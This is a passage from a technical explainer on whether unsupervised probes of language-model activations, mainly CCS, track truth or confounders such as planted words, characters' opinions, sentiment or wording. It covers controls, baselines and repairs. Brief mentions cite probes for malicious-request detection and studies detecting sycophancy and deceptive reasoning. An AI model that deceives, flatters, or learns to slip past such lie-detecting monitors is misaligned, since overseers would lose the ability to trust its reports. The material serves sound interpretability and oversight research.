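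Real datasets rarely contain anything as odd as "Banana", so the second experiment used a stated opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then gave her verdict on the review, which was "positive" or "negative" at random. On Chinchilla and T5-11B, all three methods predicted her verdict after a single mention and failed to predict the review's sentiment. The instruction-tuned model showed a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated her opinion five times.

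The probes may have found a representation of what Alice believes. But as Farquhar and colleagues note, they could also just be detecting whether Alice's word and the answer word are the same, which would be a much simpler feature. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

A third experiment removed this ambiguity because Alice did not state an opinion on the text being classified. The prompt included worked examples in which she gave the wrong topic for texts about companies, with the explanation that she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies, and on these, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, although they did well on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the right answer.

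Farquhar and colleagues chose the sign using only the texts that were not about companies. Choosing the sign with the higher overall accuracy could have moved the errors to the other topics, which would have made this result easy to miss.

#### The professor prompt

The fourth experiment compared prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, without planting a feature in the data. The default prompt asked whether a proposed answer was true or false. A second prompt began by instructing a "Professor Smith" to take each question literally and avoid popular myths. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes did poorly with the default prompt and better with the second, especially principal component analysis and k-means. A prompt with the same instructions but no professor also improved accuracy, so the invented character did not cause the improvement. The other two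 models showed less systematic differences.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for detecting knowledge should not depend on such details. A defender of CCS could reply that the instructions are more than details, because "true" can mean literally true or true in the usual way of speaking, and the longer prompt clarifies which is meant. Even so, someone without labels cannot compare the accuracy of the prompts, and so has no obvious way to choose between them.

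### Why centring does not remove the extra word

The "Banana" result seems impossible at first. If a probe gives every text ending in "Banana" a score near 1, then p⁺ ≈ p⁻ ≈ 1 for those pairs, and their consistency loss is about 1. Taking the difference within each pair should also cancel a word that both texts contain.

The word itself does cancel, but its combination with the answer word does not. As before, let *s* be the sentiment of the review and *a* the answer word, and let *r* be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". If the activations contain a term *r*·**d** for the extra word and *r*·*a*·**e** for the combination, the difference within a pair is

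h⁺ − h⁻ = 2v + 2s·w + 2r·e

The term in **d** is gone. Centring then subtracts the average difference, which is 2*v* because *s* and *r* both average zero. What is left is

2s·w + 2r·e

The first term separates the reviews by sentiment and the second by the extra word. Both have the form CCS looks for. A probe for the second term scores "positive … Banana" and "negative … Shed" high and the other two combinations low, so its scores on the two halves of each pair are opposite. Its combined answer is then "positive" for every "Banana" review. This is the probe from the first theorem, with *f* marking the extra word.

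Principal component analysis picks whichever term is larger. If *w* has length 1, *e* has length 1.5 and the two are at right angles, the variance is 4 along *w* and 9 along *e*, so the first component lies along *e*, the direction for the extra word.

The same expression explains why CCS probes with different starting points can disagree. Let α be *q*·*w* and β be *q*·*e*, where *q* is the vector of probe weights. The centred score of the "positive" copy then varies as *s*·α + *r*·β, and a probe that meets the consistency condition gives the other copy the opposite score. The probe sorts by sentiment if α is larger than β in size, and by the extra word if β is larger. In this noise-free model, scaling up the weights takes the loss to zero in both cases. But when α and β are equal in size, half of the pairs get a score of 0 and a loss of 0.25 each. This region of higher loss separates the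 two solutions, so which one training reaches can depend on the starting point.

### Plain statements and autoregressive models

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on LLaMA-30b with plain statements about science and companies, each paired with its own negation. The probes consistently reached a low loss, but their accuracy was between 50%, the lowest possible for CCS, and 57%. They give detailed results for a small non-linear network with one hidden layer of 100 units:

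| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

Only about half of the affirmative statements are true, so an average output of 0.99 means that the network at layer 56 was detecting the negation. The activations had been centred and rescaled to give both halves the same mean and spread, but this can leave other differences that a non-linear network can use.

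A linear probe can't do this, because after centring its average score is the same for both halves. Yet *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann's shorter account of the study, reports that their linear probes did no better, with accuracies of 53% to 56% and losses of 0.002 to 0.004. The probes must have used something other than the negation. They may have fitted chance patterns in the data, since there were only 550 negated company statements and each LLaMA-30b activation has 6,656 coordinates.

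Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that the problem isn't limited to any particular loss. Suppose a probe scores a statement by whether it is "true and commonly believed", and scores its negation by whether the statement is "false or not commonly believed". Exactly one of these holds, so the two probabilities add up to 1, just as they do for truth. Requiring the probe to obey more laws of probability would rule out some of these features but leave many others. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about simulated characters, whose beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

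LLaMA-30b is an autoregressive model, so it predicts each token from the ones before it. The original experiments included only one such model, GPT-J. CCS averaged 62.1% on GPT-J and 84.8% on UnifiedQA, whose encoder processes the whole text at once. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) looked into the causes in a workshop paper, *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*. They improved CCS on autoregressive models, replicating earlier work by Belrose and Mallen, and studied the effect of putting several worked examples in the prompt. They also added "early exit" baselines, which take the model's own answer from an intermediate layer. CCS adds little if these answers are as accurate as the probe.

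The same paper uses the logic of "and" to choose the sign in CCS, the last step that needed labels. If the sign is right, "A and B" is labelled true only when both parts are labelled true. If every label is flipped, "A and B" is labelled true when at least one part is, so it behaves like "A or B".

The choice of token and layer probably explains much of the poor performance. The original experiments used the last layer, where CCS on GPT-J is especially sensitive to the last tokens of the input. Burns, replying to Roger, compared this with the finding that intermediate layers do better under a misleading prompt. Levinstein and Herrmann also used late layers (52 to 60 of 60). By contrast, Schouten and Bloem got their 99% on city statements from layer 16 of 32 in Llama-2-7B, so CCS can work on an autoregressive model.

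### The case for the method

The theorems are about the loss, which Burns considers quite a bit less important than accuracy. CCS uses almost no labels, so its high accuracy on several datasets still needs an explanation. But Burns agrees that nobody knows whether the feature CCS finds corresponds to the model's beliefs.

Most of the accuracy of CCS comes from the contrast pairs. Schouten and Bloem tested what the loss contributes by training with only one of its two terms, using activations from the answer token:

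| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Removing the consistency term lowers accuracy only slightly. The confidence term matters more, and it does more than rule out the degenerate solution. When Schouten and Bloem blocked that solution in other ways and trained on consistency alone, accuracy stayed low.

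Their explanation is that a direction in which the activations hardly vary looks consistent for free, because both scores are near 0.5. What should count is how consistent the scores are relative to how much they vary. This leads to a version of CCS without random starting points. For centred activations, find the vector *q* of length 1 that maximises

−Σ (q·h⁺)(q·h⁻)

where the sum runs over all pairs. It is large when the two halves have large scores with opposite signs. The solution is the top eigenvector of a matrix, which standard software computes directly, and the further eigenvectors give the next best directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures its strength.

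This method matches CCS where CCS is reliable. On SNLI, a dataset about inference between sentences, CCS scored between 49% and 90% across 30 starting points, while the eigenvector scored 82%.

Consistency does seem to matter when activations are read at the full stop. For city statements, the first principal component of the differences scored 51% there, while CCS scored 98% and the eigenvector method 99%. The second component would have scored 97%, so the analysis had found truth but ranked another feature above it. The agreement between CCS and principal component analysis in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments therefore doesn't hold for every token and dataset.

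#### A natural case of sentiment in place of truth

The eigenvalues also help with diagnosis. On the Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, as one would expect if the pairs differ in a single feature. On the datasets where CCS is unreliable, the eigenvalues are closer in size.

One of these is COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. For example, "The host served dinner to his guests" might be followed by "His guests were gracious" or "His guests went hungry". The top eigenvector classified the answers no better than chance. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores and saw that unpleasant options scored high and pleasant ones scored low. "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. The second eigenvector predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than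 the best CCS probe.

Sentiment plays the same role here as "Banana", but nobody added it deliberately. It is present because the two options in a COPA question often differ in tone as well as in plausibility. The sentiment interpretation is based on reading a selection of examples, and counting how often the probe's output matches sentiment labels on the options would give stronger evidence.

#### How far the criticism extends

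The effect of planted opinions varies between models. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Walter Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment with Alice's dislike of capitalism on Mistral-7B, a smaller model than Chinchilla. They found that most CCS probes classified the company texts correctly and none followed Alice's opinion. Her opinion did sway the model's own answers, whose accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39%. Most of the probes therefore recovered the right answer when the model's output was wrong, as the inventors of CCS had hoped. Laurito and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents Alice's opinion less clearly.

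Farquhar and colleagues also describe one of their failed experiments in an online discussion. They wrote statements that implied a political stance and looked for probes that had found the beliefs of people who hold that stance, but mostly got inconsistent, inaccurate classifiers. They still thought it more than 95% likely that CCS would not directly help make AI systems safe, and about 70% likely that unsupervised consistency methods in general would not. They list several things that would change their minds, including an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features a method has recovered.

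### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues propose a repair for distractors such as "Banana". It changes only the preparation of the activations:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair.
2. Group these averages with a clustering algorithm. They use HDBSCAN, which doesn't need to be told the number of clusters.
3. Within each cluster, centre and rescale the "positive" copies and the "negative" copies separately.
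4. Train CCS, or another unsupervised probe, on the result.

In the "Banana" example, the average of a pair is *s*·*u* + *r*·**d**, because every term that contains the answer word cancels. If the clusters follow the extra word, *r* is constant within each cluster, so the mean difference in a cluster is 2*v* + 2*r*·*e*. Subtracting this mean from each pair's difference leaves only 2*s*·*w*.

The experiment used film reviews, activations from layer 24 of Mistral-7B and 50 probes per setting. The test data were centred in the ordinary way, because a useful probe should also work on texts that belong to none of the training clusters.

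| Method | Extra words | Extra words, clustered | Alice's opinion | Alice's opinion, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| Principal component analysis | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 94% | – | 85% | – |

The improvement for the extra words was large, and it also appeared on most of the other five models tested. For Alice's opinion, the average improvement across models was smaller, and clustering made the probes worse on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model.

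The repair assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the correct answer. Laurito and colleagues list this as a possible limitation, and it is a serious one on a sentiment template, where the average contains *s*·*u*, the plain sentiment of the review, which determines the correct answer. If the clusters followed sentiment instead of the extra word, every positive review would have the same difference, 2*v* + 2*w*, apart from noise and the extra word. Centring within the cluster would then remove the signal that the probe needs. This may be one reason the repaired probes perform well below logistic regression, although nobody has tested it.

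Clustering also doesn't remove features that combine the extra word with truth, so the truth direction could still differ between "Banana" and "Shed" texts. Nor does it help with the choice of prompt. On CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false claims that includes many common misconceptions, CCS on Mistral-7B scored 66% with the default prompt and 76% with the professor's instructions. With clustering, the figures were 65% and 76%. The professor's instructions lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 72% to 65%.

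If the distractor is known, one can centre the "Banana" pairs and the "Shed" pairs separately instead of clustering. This removes the same term without the risk that the clusters follow sentiment.

### Compare the probe with every known feature

The check is to ask, for each feature of the dataset that one can name, how well the probe's two groups match it.

The check starts with a list of properties that each have a yes-no value for every contrast pair. For a sentiment template, the list should include any opinion stated in the prompt, the source of the review, whether the review is longer than the median, and its first and last words. For questions with two options, it should also include which option comes first and which has the more positive tone. Most of these properties need no human labels. The correct answer should be on the list too and does need labels, but a sample is enough,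 because with 100 labelled pairs the standard deviation of a chance result is 5 percentage points.

The next step is to train CCS from many starting points, perhaps 50, and to run principal component analysis and k-means as well. For each probe and each feature, the score is the share of held-out pairs on which the probe's answer matches the feature, or one minus that share if that is larger. With 600 pairs and 20 unrelated features, the best score averages about 54% by chance. Untrained random probes give a stricter baseline because they also pick up prominent features.

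It's important to report the results from every starting point. Burns and colleagues kept only the probe with the lowest loss. If two features both allow a loss near zero, that choice is close to arbitrary and hides the disagreement between probes. The procedure is also worth repeating with at least three wordings of the prompt.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all probes match the correct answer, under every prompt | The correct answer is the most prominent difference within pairs | Test on other datasets |
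| Most probes match another feature | That feature's combination with the answer word is more prominent | Centre separately for each value of the feature, and retrain |
| Some starting points match the answer and others match another feature | Two features of similar prominence | Compute the eigenvectors and compare each with the list |
| Low training loss but no match with anything | The probe fits accidents, or uses a feature missing from the list | Check the held-out loss; read the pairs with the most extreme scores |
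| The match changes with the prompt | The prompt changes which feature is prominent, or what the model computes | Report the full range, and question the model under each prompt |

This table can't reveal a confounder that nearly always matches the correct answer, such as the source website when most positive reviews and few negative ones come from the same site. Cross-tabulating the features before training shows which pairs are too closely related to tell apart.

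## Compare the probe with the wording alone

Comparing a probe with a list of known features misses any confounder that nobody thought to list, such as a turn of phrase, a number word or a habit of whoever wrote the false statements. Two controls cover wording more broadly. In one, you change the text so that it keeps its form but loses its meaning, and compare the probe's results before and after. In the other, you train a classifier on the words alone, without a language model, and compare its accuracy with the probe's.

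### Replacing "not" with a nonsense word

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied the first control to CCS. Their labels are "harmful" and "safe" instead of false and true. Each pair contains a prejudiced statement and a safe counterpart, and the pairs come in three datasets:

- *Mixed* has 622 pairs. Some are negations and others are independent rewordings, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields".
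- *Not* has 625 pairs in which one statement is supposed to be the negation of the other.
- *ttt* has the same 625 pairs, with the nonsense word "ttt" in place of every "not".

They added "Yes" to one copy of each statement and "No" to another, which gives four texts per pair, and ran CCS at every layer of 16 models. Nine are versions of BERT, DeBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo with under 2 billion parameters. The other seven are versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 with up to 9 billion.

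On the mixed and "not" datasets, CCS reached 62.5% accuracy in 19% of the small models' layers and 52.4% of the large models' layers. It reached 75% accuracy in 1.6% of the small models' layers and 28% of the large models' layers. The small models therefore showed little separation for the control to test, so the useful evidence comes from the large ones.

### Two measures of consistency

Sadiekh and colleagues also measured whether the four probabilities in a pair fit together. Write S⁺ and S⁻ for the probe's probabilities on the safe statement followed by "Yes" and by "No", and H⁺ and H⁻ for the same two on the harmful statement. A probe that accepts the safe statement should reject the harmful one, so S⁺ should be close to H⁻, and S⁻ close to H⁺. Polar consistency measures the distance from this ideal:

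polar consistency = ½[(S⁺ − H⁻)² + (S⁻ − H⁺)²] × sign(S⁺ − H⁺) × sign(H⁻ − S⁻)

The two signs make the result negative when the "Yes" texts favour one statement and the "No" texts favour the other. The second measure is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

contradiction index = S⁺·H⁺ + S⁻·H⁻

For a coherent probe, the polar consistency and the contradiction index should both be close to zero. If S⁺ = 0.92, S⁻ = 0.08, H⁺ = 0.11 and H⁻ = 0.89, both signs are positive, so the polar consistency is ½[0.03² + 0.03²] = 0.0009. The contradiction index is 0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89 = 0.17.

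This is the first row below. The next three rows are also examples from Sadiekh and colleagues, and the last is an added case in which the probe's output is nearly neutral between true and false.

| Case | S⁺ | S⁻ | H⁺ | H⁻ | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, prefers the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Coherent, prefers the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
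| Contradictory | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No clear polarity | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Undecided | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.0001 | 0.51 |

Polar consistency is near zero for both the undecided probe and the coherent ones, so a low value alone does not distinguish them. The contradiction index does, but it fails on the probe without a clear polarity, which scores lower than either coherent probe because two of its four probabilities are close to zero. Neither measure depends on which statement the probe prefers. The 2025 extended version of *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* therefore warns against relying on polar consistency, the contradiction index or accuracy alone.

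At the large models' layers with at least 75% accuracy, the median polar consistency was 0.055, but the median contradiction index was 0.410. If a probe gives every pair the same coherent probabilities, *c* and 1 − *c*, its index is 2*c*(1 − *c*), which equals 0.41 when *c* is about 0.71. A probe that, with full confidence, accepts exactly one statement in 59% of pairs and accepts or rejects both in the rest would also average 0.41. So even where accuracy was good, the probes were either rather unsure or wrong about a sizeable share of pairs.

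### What the "ttt" result supports

In the large models, polar consistency differed by only 0.030 on average between the mixed and "not" datasets, and the contradiction index by only 0.073. Replacing "not" with "ttt" changed them much more, by 0.274 and 0.322. Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that their measures respond to meaningful polarity and not to surface patterns.

A probe with 75% accuracy can't be relying on the word "not" alone. "Not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a classifier that labels statements harmful if they contain "not" and safe otherwise is right only 53% of the time. If the probe does use "not", it must combine the word with other content.

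But such a combination need not amount to understanding the sentence. In "Women are not suited for leadership roles", "not" comes before a favourable word, and the statement is harmful. A probe could learn that "not" with a favourable word means harmful, and "not" with an unfavourable word means safe. Llama-2-13B linearly encodes the XOR of "not" with something as arbitrary as the name "Alice", so it could plausibly encode this XOR too. Replacing "not" would defeat both this probe and one that uses the sentence's meaning.

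The nonsense word may also lower accuracy by itself. The extended version tests other replacements, including "moo", "urm", "432" and a row of slashes. Wherever a model had separated the original statements with at least 62.5% accuracy, every replacement lowered the accuracy. The effect therefore isn't specific to "ttt", but all of these tokens are out of place in the sentence. Two more test sentences would help to distinguish the effect of an odd token from the effect of losing the negation. "Women are ttt not suited for leadership roles" has the odd token but keeps the negation, while "Women are now suited for leadership roles" drops the negation and stays grammatical. If the probe's output depends on meaning, it should stay the same after the first change and flip after the second. The probe should stay fixed throughout, since a retrained one may find a different feature in the altered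 text.

In one of the small models, a version of DeBERTa fine-tuned to detect hate speech, the pattern of harmful and safe activations looked much the same in all three datasets, including "ttt". Sadiekh and colleagues suggest that this model's representations are more robust because it processes text in both directions. A simpler possibility is that most of the separation between harmful and safe activations came from words other than "not".

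The most obvious possibility is that the probe is reading sentiment. The safe counterpart of "Women are too emotional to lead" is a compliment as well as a denial. Even the "not" dataset contains such pairs. "Single mothers are not responsible parents" is paired with "Single mothers raise their children responsibly", and "Indigenous cultures are not advanced" is paired with a statement that calls them "advanced and vibrant". This explanation is an inference from the examples, and nobody has tested it on these data. One could test it by scoring both statements in every pair with an ordinary sentiment classifier, then measuring the probe's accuracy on the pairs where the safe statement has the less positive tone.

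### Keeping the form and changing the content

The opposite replacement removes the content that justifies the label and keeps the rest. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *False Sense of Security* for probes that detect malicious requests. They had GPT-4o change "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread" and make similar changes throughout four sets of malicious prompts. The new prompts are all harmless, so a probe that detects harmful content should label them benign.

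The probes still labelled most of the harmless versions malicious. Across three models and two sets of benign training data, accuracy was 98.6% to 100% on the original prompts and 8% to 37% on the harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% on the two sets that Wang and colleagues tested. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the malicious prompts. They had also learned individual words, since they flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process" as malicious.

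The "How to make a bread" test gives a clearer answer than the "ttt" test because the correct label after the change is known. A probe that relies on content and one that relies on form classify that prompt differently, but both are expected to fail on "ttt".

Wang and colleagues also ran the second control. A naive Bayes classifier, which just adds up the evidence from single words and short phrases, reached accuracies of 84% to 100% on the original data, mostly over 95%. The activation probes all exceeded 98%. Accuracy on this data therefore can't show whether a probe relies on wording. The comparison alone wouldn't have shown that the probes do, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy using different information.

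### A floor and a ceiling for the probe's score

Garg turns the second control into a general procedure, in which a probe's score has to be read against two reference points. The *floor* is the score that a classifier can reach from a restricted description of the input, which the researcher declares in advance. The *ceiling* is the best score that anything could reach from the full input. The distance between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

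normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg represents each statement in Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets by its n-grams (single words, pairs of adjacent words, and runs of two to four characters). TF-IDF weighting gives less weight to n-grams that appear in more statements. Garg tries four kinds of classifier, one of them linear, chooses the one that does best on a validation set, and uses its test accuracy as the floor. The ceiling is 1, because someone with enough knowledge of the world could tell from the statement whether it is true.

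The floor depends on what a classifier can learn from the probe's training data alone, so it can be lower than the ceiling even though a statement's words contain everything needed to judge it. For example, a few thousand statements about cities don't reveal which country an unseen city is in. Any performance above the floor must come from the model's stored knowledge or its computation.

| Statements | Accuracy from wording alone |
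|---|---|
| Cities | 0.46 |
| Negated cities | 0.45 |
| Spanish translations | 0.65 |
| Negated Spanish translations | 0.49 |
| Two city statements joined by "and" | 0.56 |
| Two city statements joined by "or" | 0.53 |
| Companies | 0.53 |
| CommonClaim (assorted claims) | 0.62 |
| CounterFact (assorted facts) | 0.53 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.99 |
| "x is smaller than y" | 0.97 |

Most of these values are near chance. The figure for Spanish translations is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.76, because that dataset has only 354 statements. The values slightly below 0.5 for cities may be another effect of a random split.

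Wording alone classifies the number comparisons almost perfectly, so a probe's score of 0.99 on held-out comparisons is almost no evidence that it detects truth. The same score on city statements, however, would be strong evidence that the activations contain more than wording.

Transfer between datasets is a harder test, because phrases learned on one rarely help on another. Garg trained the wording classifiers on the same source datasets as the published difference-of-means probes and applied both to the same targets:

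| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, Llama-2-13B | Probe, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than + smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities + negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the normalised score is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94, so the probes must have detected something the two tasks share.

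The probe may be detecting something other than truth. As with the city statements, a probe that only tracked how likely the text is could pass this test, because truth correlates at 0.95 with the log probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to the translations. The second row is better evidence because the correlation for negated translations is −0.89, so such a probe would get most of them wrong.

### Why wording alone can be perfectly wrong

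An accuracy of 0.00 takes as much information as an accuracy of 1.00. Here it follows from the way Marks and Tegmark built the two datasets. They took the 45 numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine that are not multiples of ten, and wrote a statement for each of the 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs. Both datasets use the same pairs. Every "larger than" statement thus has a twin with the same numbers in the same order and the opposite label:

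| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| Ninety-eight is larger than fifty-one. | True |
| Ninety-eight is smaller than fifty-one. | False |
| Fifty-one is larger than ninety-eight. | False |
| Fifty-one is smaller than ninety-eight. | True |

A classifier trained on the wording of "larger than" statements learns to associate a high first number with "true" and "than ninety" with "false". The word "larger" is in every training statement, so it can't help distinguish them. "Smaller" never occurs in training, so it doesn't affect the score. The classifier therefore gives each "smaller than" statement roughly the same score as the "larger than" statement with the same numbers in the same order. Those two statements have opposite truth values, so its accuracy on "smaller than" is about one minus its accuracy on "larger than".

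As in a sentiment template, the label is a product of two features, here the order of the numbers and the choice of "larger" or "smaller".

The probe on Llama-2-13B makes nearly the same mistake, with an accuracy of 0.07. This fits the activations, in which the two datasets separate in opposite directions. In Llama-2-7B, Marks and Tegmark saw the statements cluster by individual words such as "eighty". In the 70B model, both datasets separate along a common direction, so the probe's accuracy of 0.55 looks low. Its threshold may not fit the new statements, or the order of the numbers may still contribute about as much to the probe as truth does. The AUROC would help distinguish these explanations because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

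The match between 0.00 and 0.07 doesn't prove that the 13B probe relies on wording, though. The model may well compute which number is larger and represent the result more prominently than the truth of the statement. The probe would then track that result instead of truth, and would reverse for the same reason as a city probe on negated statements. Training on both datasets together breaks the link between number order and truth, and the 0.97 on Spanish came from a probe trained this way.

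For negated cities, the wording baseline falls below chance for a less systematic reason. The classifier that scored best on the validation data, a set of shallow decision trees, memorised some of the city–country pairs when Garg refitted it on all the training statements. Each pair has the opposite label in the negated dataset. The linear classifier memorised less and stayed near chance, at 0.47.

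When the floor is well below chance, the normalised score is meaningless, so Garg reports the raw accuracies instead. For the 70B probe on "smaller than", the formula would give (0.55 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.55. That score would normally mean the probe had closed over half of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy, but this probe is barely better than guessing.

### Making the baseline fair

The score from wording alone depends heavily on the property being detected. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for detecting toxic text and jailbreaks from single words and word pairs. Sentiment was harder, because of phrases like "not bad". For sycophantic answers, a similar classifier in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the activation probe on Gemma-3-12B, and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama-3.1-8B.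 *The Point of No Return* (2026) reports that word-based classifiers were close to chance at predicting when a model's reasoning commits to a deception, although the activations contained a useful signal.

The text baseline needs the same training examples and the same split as the probe, because an unfairly weak baseline makes any probe look good. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word-based AUROC for toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000. Trying more than one kind of text classifier also helps. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used both n-grams and pretrained sentence embeddings to predict which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading cues, both baselines scored about 62%, while probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored 79%.

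In sentiment templates, a linear classifier on word counts can't combine the review with the answer word. Its accuracy would be near 50%, so nearly all of the probe's accuracy above chance would seem to go beyond the wording. The right baseline predicts the review's sentiment from its words, then flips the prediction when the answer word is "negative". If word counts classify 80% of the reviews correctly, this baseline classifies about 80% of the completed texts correctly. Schouten and Bloem's average of 87% for CCS on film reviews would then be (0.87 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.35 of the headroom.

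The normalised score becomes unstable when the floor is high. At a floor of 0.97, one percentage point of accuracy changes it by 0.33. Garg had this problem with published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chat. The wording alone predicted these attributes with accuracies between 0.92 and 0.98, about the same as the probes, because language models had written the chats to reveal them. Garg concludes that such accuracies can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user. No analysis of the existing dataset can settle the question, so a different one is needed.

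### Random labels and control tasks

Refitting a probe on shuffled labels doesn't detect a confounder. Suppose every true statement in a dataset names China and no false one does. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to the word "China" as well as their link to truth. The probe fitted to the original labels will then be much more accurate than the one fitted to shuffled labels, even if it has only learned to detect the word.

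Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed random labels that keep some structure. They studied probes that identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gives each distinct word a random part of speech and uses it wherever the word appears, so every "dog" might be labelled a verb. Because the same words recur in the test data, a probe can do well on the control task by memorising each word's label. With fully shuffled labels, it would score at chance on the test data. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

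| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the network is far better at memorising arbitrary labels, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, which would give the probe there an advantage unrelated to grammar.

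*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because labels that are both random and fixed make the task rather trivial and unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best possible model for such a task memorises the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that one method scored 74.5% on the control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. The results conflict because activations encode which word is present, so success on the control task isn't due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, which also counts the effort of learning them.

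What the objection treats as a flaw is useful for studying a truth probe, because the aim is to find out which words the probe could use. One can give each country a random label, apply it to every statement that names the country, train a probe on these labels, and test it on new cities. A high score means that the country is easy to read from the activation and that a probe could exploit any imbalance between countries, but it doesn't show that the truth probe does so.

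A variant in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) comes closer to that question. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well using position alone. The control shuffles labels among activations from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between activations and labels. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

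Researchers can do the same with truth labels by shuffling them among statements that name the same country or come from the same source. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can beat chance on held-out statements only by using differences between the groups. The extra accuracy of a probe trained on the original labels therefore measures what the activations add within each group.

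## Test the probe where sentiment and other cues point against truth

A probe can beat a wording-only baseline and still rely on a cue other than truth, such as a statement's sentiment, because activations may encode the cue better than word counts do. To check for this, you find a cue that correlates with truth in the training data, then test the probe on statements where the cue would predict the wrong label.

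### The test for sentiment

Suppose 80% of the true training statements are positive in tone and 80% of the false ones negative. A probe that detects only tone and labels positive statements true is right on 80% of new statements with the same mix. On balanced data, where half of the true statements and half of the false ones are positive, it is right 50% of the time. On reversed data, where 80% of the true statements are negative and 80% of the false ones positive, it is right 20% of the time. A probe that detects only truth has the same accuracy on all three datasets.

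The test needs statements in all four combinations of truth and tone:

| | Positive tone | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|
| True | Penicillin cures many bacterial infections. | Penicillin can cause fatal allergic reactions. |
| True | Lifeboats saved about 700 people from the Titanic. | More than 1,000 people died when the Titanic sank. |
| False | Penicillin cures diabetes. | Penicillin causes diabetes. |
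| False | Everyone aboard the Titanic survived. | Everyone aboard the Titanic died. |

Each topic appears in every combination, so the probe can't use the topic as a substitute for tone.

Most probes will fall between the two extremes. Let *A* be the accuracy on statements where tone and truth agree (true and positive, or false and negative), *O* the accuracy where they are opposed, and *c* the share of statements where they agree. Then

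accuracy = c·A + (1 − c)·O

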